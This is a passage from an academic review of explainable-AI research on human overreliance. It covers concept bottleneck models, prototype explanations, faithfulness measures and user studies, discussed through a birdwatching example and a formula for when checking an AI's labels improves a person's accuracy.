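Leakage is hard to notice from outside because it doesn't make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that recognises men partly from the name of a basketball team, which it encodes in the concept "young". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to pass only yes-or-no values to the last stage. In the sparrow example, 0.97 and 0.88 would both become "yes", and the difference between them would disappear.

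*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that such remedies can do more harm than good. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga compared two bird classifiers with the same 22 concepts. The one that used only those concepts got 47.6 per cent of species right, while the one that could also use 500 unnamed values got 73.3 per cent.

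The second model still used its concepts sensibly, because Espinosa Zarlenga had penalised it during training for predicting wrong labels from the true concept values. Of the five inputs that counted most towards each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3. Two copies of the concepts-only model, trained from different random starting points, shared about 4.5. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an explanation from a model that is usually wrong.

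He is probably right about the walker, since 26 more correct labels in every hundred help her more than a complete list of reasons. But she would still struggle with the remaining mistakes, because any of the 500 unnamed values could have caused them, even if all the concepts on her screen were correct.

Leakage probably does not explain much of what user studies of CBMs found. Bogani and colleagues' sparrow model labelled every test photo correctly when given the true concepts. Its wrong labels must therefore generally have come with a visible mistake in the list of concepts, yet people accepted nearly half of those labels.

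#### Concepts discovered afterwards

Other methods look for concepts in an ordinary network that is already trained. They find recurring patterns in its internal values, illustrate each pattern with image patches, and rate its importance for the label. The label doesn't depend on the explanation, so researchers must check that the two agree.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested existing measures of faithfulness. They built a perfect explanation from a network's own weights, then replaced each concept's importance with a random number, and finally made the concepts random as well. Any useful measure should give a lower score at each step. One measure still gave a perfect score with random importances because it never used them. Another scored the completely random explanation much higher than the perfect one.

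Their simpler measure adds up the concepts, weighted by importance, and compares the sum with the network's output. With random importances, the sum still produced the network's label 97.5 per cent of the time. But on average it put 86 per cent of the probability on the wrong classes, so it was almost useless for judging how confident the network was or which other labels came close.

None of the seven published methods they tested was faithful by their measure. On photos of everyday objects, the best one misplaced about 20 per cent of the probability. Another reproduced the network's label 99.7 per cent of the time but misplaced 38 per cent of the probability. They gave each method only five concepts per class, but for most methods, adding more brought little or no lasting improvement.

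These results don't apply directly to CBMs or ProtoPNet, and no users took part, but they show why a user can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. She can check that the patches suit the label. She could even add up the concepts and confirm that they lead to the label, but an explanation with random importances would nearly always lead to it too.

### People can miss what a display reveals

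People sometimes see evidence of a problem in an explanation but don't treat it as a problem. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that labelled photos of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. To explain each label, the AI showed five other images that supposedly affected it in the same way. If all five had the same background as the photo, the AI was relying on the background, which had nothing to do with the danger, whereas varied backgrounds meant it was correctly ignoring them.

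Each person rated 128 examples on a scale from 0 to 100. For each feature, either all or only some of the images matched the photo.

| Feature | Rating when all images matched | Rating when the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rewarded the AI for tracking the three relevant features but didn't penalise it for relying on the background. Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred matching ones. When the images showed the wrong distance, people even gave higher ratings if the background matched. The instructions had warned them that overly similar images would raise doubts about how well the AI would handle new situations.

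Müller and Klausing suggest that people swapped a difficult question for an easier one. They may have asked whether the images showed the things that matter for danger, rather than what the AI had used. A person who does this ignores the background. Similarly, the walker might ask whether two birds look alike, when she needs to know whether the resemblance distinguishes one species from another.

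An earlier experiment supports part of this. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people rated a similar AI. Their ratings averaged 54.8 points when the images showed various actions in the right place and 56.6 when they all showed the same wrong action. The varied actions could mean that the AI had learned the general concept of being on the tracks, whereas the repeated wrong action was a mistake, but people didn't rate the varied images higher. Larger faults did lower the ratings, to 39.9 when the images showed the person in the wrong position relative to the tracks and to 31.9 when they matched only in something like red clothing.

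People's own opinion of the label mattered at least as much as the images. When the AI labeled a scene dangerous, it scored 44.3 points with irrelevant images if people agreed with the label, but only 40.7 with closely matching images if they disagreed.

Neither experiment measured overreliance, because participants judged each label before they saw the images that explained it. The AI was imaginary, and the participants weren't railway experts. Müller and Klausing point out that concept images did help people detect such faults in earlier studies, where the irrelevant feature stood alone in a small patch, such as a watermark on an x-ray. People seem to have more trouble when they must infer the fault from a feature that repeats across several complete scenes.

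### Confirmation bias or a readiness to accept

Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions in HIVE to confirmation bias. The term usually means seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. If the walker reads "clay-coloured sparrow" first, she may look for similarities between the patches and overlook a difference in the crown.

A user may also see the patches accurately and accept the label anyway, because she expects software to be right or because the wording of the question "Is this prediction correct?" leads her to say yes when she is unsure. This acceptance bias means she requires less evidence to agree, whereas confirmation bias changes how strong the evidence looks to her.

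How the question is asked can't fully explain why people tend to accept the predictions, though. In *PCNN*, people answered the same question about the same classifier's predictions, and were much less likely to accept them when the examples included other candidate species.

Confirmation bias doesn't explain everything. Kim and colleagues designed their four-choice task partly to reduce it, by not telling participants which species the model had chosen. If people could read the evidence well but were swayed by the model's answer, they should have done well on this task. But when the model was wrong about a bird, they picked the correct species only 26.4 per cent of the time with GradCAM and 32.0 per cent with BagNet, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. At least for heatmaps, then, much of the problem lies in the evidence people are shown.

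An experimenter could separate the two biases by showing all participants the same photo and the same pairs of patches, but telling only a random half that the model had chosen this species. The other half would hear only that it was one of several candidates. Participants would then mark any differences they found between the patches, rate how similar the patches looked, and finally say whether the species was correct.

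If confirmation bias is at work, people who know the model's choice should find fewer differences between the same patches, and rate them as more similar, than people who don't. If both groups find as many differences and give the same ratings, but those who know the choice accept the species more often, they have only lowered their standard of evidence. Ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, because someone who has already decided to accept the species may give a high rating to be consistent. The number of differences people mark is harder to fake, especially if the experimenter pays them for each real one.

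The experimenter could also tell a random half of each group that only 50 per cent of the species shown are correct, and pay everyone the same amount for catching a mistake as for accepting a correct answer. A simple bias toward accepting the model's answers should then shrink, even if people see the patches as before. If it does, an app could reduce overreliance by telling the walker how often it is wrong. If knowing the model's choice changes what people see, the app would work better if it let the walker compare the patches before it named the bird.

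## What appropriate reliance requires of an explanation

The walker can always skip the explanations and accept every label. If the app is right 80 per cent of the time, she will be too, with no effort. Studying patches or concepts is worthwhile only if it gets her a better result.

### When checking beats accepting everything

Let p be the model's accuracy, and let H and F again be the shares of right and wrong labels that she accepts. She judges correctly when she accepts a right label or rejects a wrong one, so

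joint accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

If she accepts everything, H and F are both 1 and her joint accuracy is p. Judging case by case beats this only if (1 − p)(1 − F) is greater than p(1 − H), which means that she must catch more wrong labels than she throws away right ones. Solving for p gives

p < (1 − F) / [(1 − F) + (1 − H)]

With the rates that Kim and colleagues measured for ProtoPNet in HIVE, the threshold is 0.464/(0.464 + 0.268), or about 63 per cent. But the model is right 79.9 per cent of the time. Someone who judged its labels at those rates would be correct in 68 per cent of cases, 12 points worse than if she had accepted every label.

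The table applies the formula to other displays, using acceptance rates from the experiments described earlier. The rates for melanomas, emails and sparrows are approximate.

| Display | H | F | Checking wins if the model's accuracy is below | Model's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 52% | 82% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 63% | 80% |
| Melanoma features | 82% | 68% | 64% | 81% |
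| Photos of five rival birds | 80% | 51% | 71% | 89% |
| Email concepts | 87% | 32% | 84% | 92% |
| Sparrow concepts | 90% | 50% | 83% | 81% |

Only the sparrow concepts pass, by two points, and the rates behind that figure could be off by up to five.

The HIVE rows are illustrations rather than forecasts. The HIVE participants saw no species names, and half of the predictions they judged were wrong. Davoodi and colleagues also object that the participants never saw the similarity scores. Someone who knew the app was usually right would probably accept more of its labels, which would raise both H and F.

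She could also reject only the labels whose explanations look worst. In theory, even a weak ability to spot mistakes would then make her slightly more accurate than if she accepted every label. If the app is right 80 per cent of the time and she has the d′ of 0.53 calculated for ProtoPNet, she does best by rejecting about one label in 300, which raises her accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A d′ of 1 could raise it by 1.4 points, but a gain of five points would require a d′ of about 1.5, nearly three times ProtoPNet's.

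How often a person follows an AI's recommendations is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person is right every time if they override only the wrong recommendations, but just a third of the time if they override only correct ones.

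The formula counts a correct rejection as a success, which is fair when there are only two possible answers. With 200 species, a walker who rejects "clay-coloured sparrow" still has to name the bird. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses among 1,000 classes and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Someone who gets 80 per cent right alone would then get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent right. The walker can name almost no birds alone, so even perfect explanations would hardly let her name more birds correctly than the app does, though they would keep wrong names out of her notebook.

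### When mistakes have different costs

Suppose that accepting a wrong label is k times as bad as rejecting a right one. Checking then beats accepting everything if

k > p(1 − H) / [(1 − p)(1 − F)]

For ProtoPNet, this means that k must be above 2.3. But once k is above pH/[(1 − p)F], or 5.4, rejecting everything is better than checking, which amounts to not using the app. At HIVE's rates, ProtoPNet's patches are therefore worth checking only if a wrong acceptance is between 2.3 and 5.4 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If the walker were picking mushrooms for dinner, k would be far higher, so she should neither use the app nor pick the mushrooms.

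### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves joint decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their argument has roughly three premises:

1. A person and a model can outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the person can tell in which cases to overrule the model.
2. An account of how the model reached its answer rarely tells her this, because a model can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one.
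3. An explanation does tell her this if it lets her check the answer with less effort than it would take to work it out.

A person who follows one fixed policy, such as always accepting the model's predictions, can at best match the model's performance. Overruling the model at random would not help either.

For the second premise, they compare two explanations that both highlight text. In the first, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, which is enough to confirm the answer. In the second, an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will probably agree with the AI.

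This premise has exceptions. In an earlier experiment, people rejected nearly every wrong answer when they saw that the model had also failed on both of the similar cases shown. Those cases didn't verify anything about the answer, but it was enough that they showed the model was unreliable on questions of that kind. Fok and Weld themselves allow that an explanation can reveal a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer model highlighting something outside the lung. So "only" is too strong, unless verification includes any evidence that is much more common with right answers than with wrong ones.

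The third premise works best for mazes. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. The check works in only one direction, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. The person must also know what a valid solution looks like, and the walker doesn't know that about sparrows.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. The pair did not outperform both in 21 of the other 24, including HIVE. In the remaining three, one of which used nearest neighbours, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the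 results were known. It would be more convincing if people who hadn't seen the results had done so. HIVE is also a poor test of the claim, because it didn't measure how well people did alone.

If the argument is right, it weakens one of the main selling points of ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models (CBMs), that their explanations show the model's real calculation. Fok and Weld consider showing the real calculation largely irrelevant to a single decision. By their reasoning, a field-guide page showing how to tell the two sparrows apart would help the walker more than the app's true similarity scores, even if the app had never used the page.

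### What the walker can verify

If the app lists "pale crown stripe: absent" and the bird's crown is visible in the photo, the user can check that concept in a second. Whether checking the concepts also checks the label depends on the model. Correcting the concepts fixed every wrong label in the sparrow experiment but few in the email experiment, where a reader could confirm every listed concept and still accept a wrong label.

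Suppose the app lists "streaked nape: present" because that is typical of the species, but the back of the bird's neck is out of sight. She can't confirm or refute the concept, so it doesn't help her check the label. The app should say that the nape isn't visible, or leave the concept out.

A prototype match is harder to classify, because she can see both heads and judge whether they look alike. But she verifies only the resemblance, and a Brewer's sparrow also resembles a clay-coloured sparrow. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where a person has to find the nearest one. They expect that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit wouldn't help, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. They expect that drawing all three paths would help. A prototype from the predicted species is like the single path. Photos of rival species, which made people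 accept fewer wrong labels, are closer to drawing all three.

The argument also has a gap, because an explanation that makes checking possible doesn't ensure that anyone checks. With the sparrow concepts, people still accepted nearly half of the wrong labels.

### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. On this view, explanations fail to reduce overreliance when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

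They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first study, 340 people saw either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that showing the path made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the large ones by 1.74 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is a difference in log-odds, as the size of their estimates suggests, someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without a path would accept about 15 per cent of them with one.

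Other studies changed the cost of checking or the reward for a right answer:

- Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighted path but took more effort to follow. They didn't reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, while the highlighted path did better than the directions in both medium and large mazes.
- Fifteen people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong suggestion. (Each saw only about three, so the true rate could still be several per cent.)
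- When 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus, they overrelied less if a correct answer earned 50 cents than if it earned one cent.
- In a study of 76 people, participants could take a lower reward in exchange for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for one in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

This is good evidence that people overrely on a model partly because they choose not to make the effort to check it, at least when they are able to. It also fits the finding that about a third of the people who could change a CBM's concepts never did.

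The results apply only partly to bird identification. Vasconcelos and colleagues drew the wrong paths through their mazes so that each contains a visible mistake. They call these explanations "perfect" and point out that the highlights used for image classifiers are less complete. When ProtoPNet mislabels a sparrow, its matched patches may contain nothing that a newcomer would recognise as a mistake. A bonus of 50 cents might make the walker look longer, but she still wouldn't know which stripe matters. The blue path is even harder to imitate, because an app would have to detect its own mistakes to mark them, and if it could do that reliably, it should correct them instead.

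Skin lesions are an intermediate case. A dermatologist can check whether a mole really has black dots at its edge, and she has strong reasons to get the diagnosis right. But she can't tell from the dots alone whether the mole is a melanoma, so she has verified only a piece of evidence, not the diagnosis. Checking also takes time. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to engage with explanations for individual patients and asked instead for proof that the tool had passed clinical validation.

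### Answering before seeing the prediction

A designer can also change when or how people see an explanation without changing the explanation itself. Evaluations of such remedies need to report H and F separately, because people can resist wrong advice simply by resisting all advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that, in a task about art, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42.

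*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they followed an AI. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. One design made people answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only on request. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people.

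The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs, which didn't differ significantly. The first row is a rough calculation from the overall accuracy.

| Measure | Shown immediately | Designs that make people think |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was right | about 72% | about 67% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
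| Right answers overall | 56% | 57% |

The designs cut overreliance by 16 points, but people apparently also followed fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If people kept following correct and incorrect suggestions at the same rates, these designs would lower accuracy with any model that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. On cases the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did worse than people working alone, who got 49 per cent right.

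Participants found the more demanding designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. This was true for the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. For finding the ingredient to replace, the two groups improved by similar amounts (from 8 to 29 per cent for those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent for the others).

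Answering first would not help the walker much, because she has no answer to give. Before the app shows its label, she could instead record whether she sees a crown stripe. Nobody has tested this with prototypes, but it would give her an observation of her own to compare with the explanation.

### Adapting explanations to trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) changed what people saw according to how much they trusted the AI. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 rounds, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

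Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they followed it. When they disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason first tried showing a supporting explanation only when trust was below 5. At those moments, people rejected 13 to 31 per cent fewer correct answers, depending on the task, and their accuracy rose. This mainly raises the rate at which people accept correct answers (H). It doesn't change the rate at which they accept wrong answers (F) when trust is high, which is when they accept the most of them. To address this, the researchers tested counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI might be wrong. Showing these only when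 trust was above 8 reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent.

The sum of the two error rates also fell in both cases, so people didn't just trade one kind of mistake for the other. Showing supporting explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but a message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

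These are among the most promising results for any remedy, though each condition had only 20 or 30 people. They also depend on participants learning the right answer after every round and reporting their trust, and the walker does neither. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the events of the session, mainly how often the AI had been right so far, but none of their methods could reliably detect when trust was high or low. The explanations were also written reasons, not patches. For a bird app, the closest equivalent to a counter-explanation would be the best match from a rival species.

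### Written explanations and visible contradictions

Two of HIVE's researchers later helped run a similar test with a language model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The last two columns are illustrations calculated from the average rates.

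| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. People did badly overall because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

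Sources let people verify an answer, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question.

Which display is better depends on how accurate the model is. If acceptance rates stayed the same, sources alone would lead to more correct answers than explanations alone when the model is right less than about 75 per cent of the time. Above that, explanations alone would lead to more correct answers because they make people accept more of the model's answers, though accepting every answer would lead to even more.

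Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can find this kind of mistake without knowing the answer. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it didn't. This evidence is limited because the contradictions arose by chance, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

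A concept list could contain a similar contradiction if the app also stated its rule. If the walker reads that clay-coloured sparrows have a pale crown stripe and Brewer's sparrows don't, she can question the label "Brewer's sparrow" when the list includes the stripe. A pair of matched patches contains no statement that could conflict with the label. However, nine of the 12 wrong written explanations were consistent, and people accepted wrong answers most often when those answers came with one of these nine.
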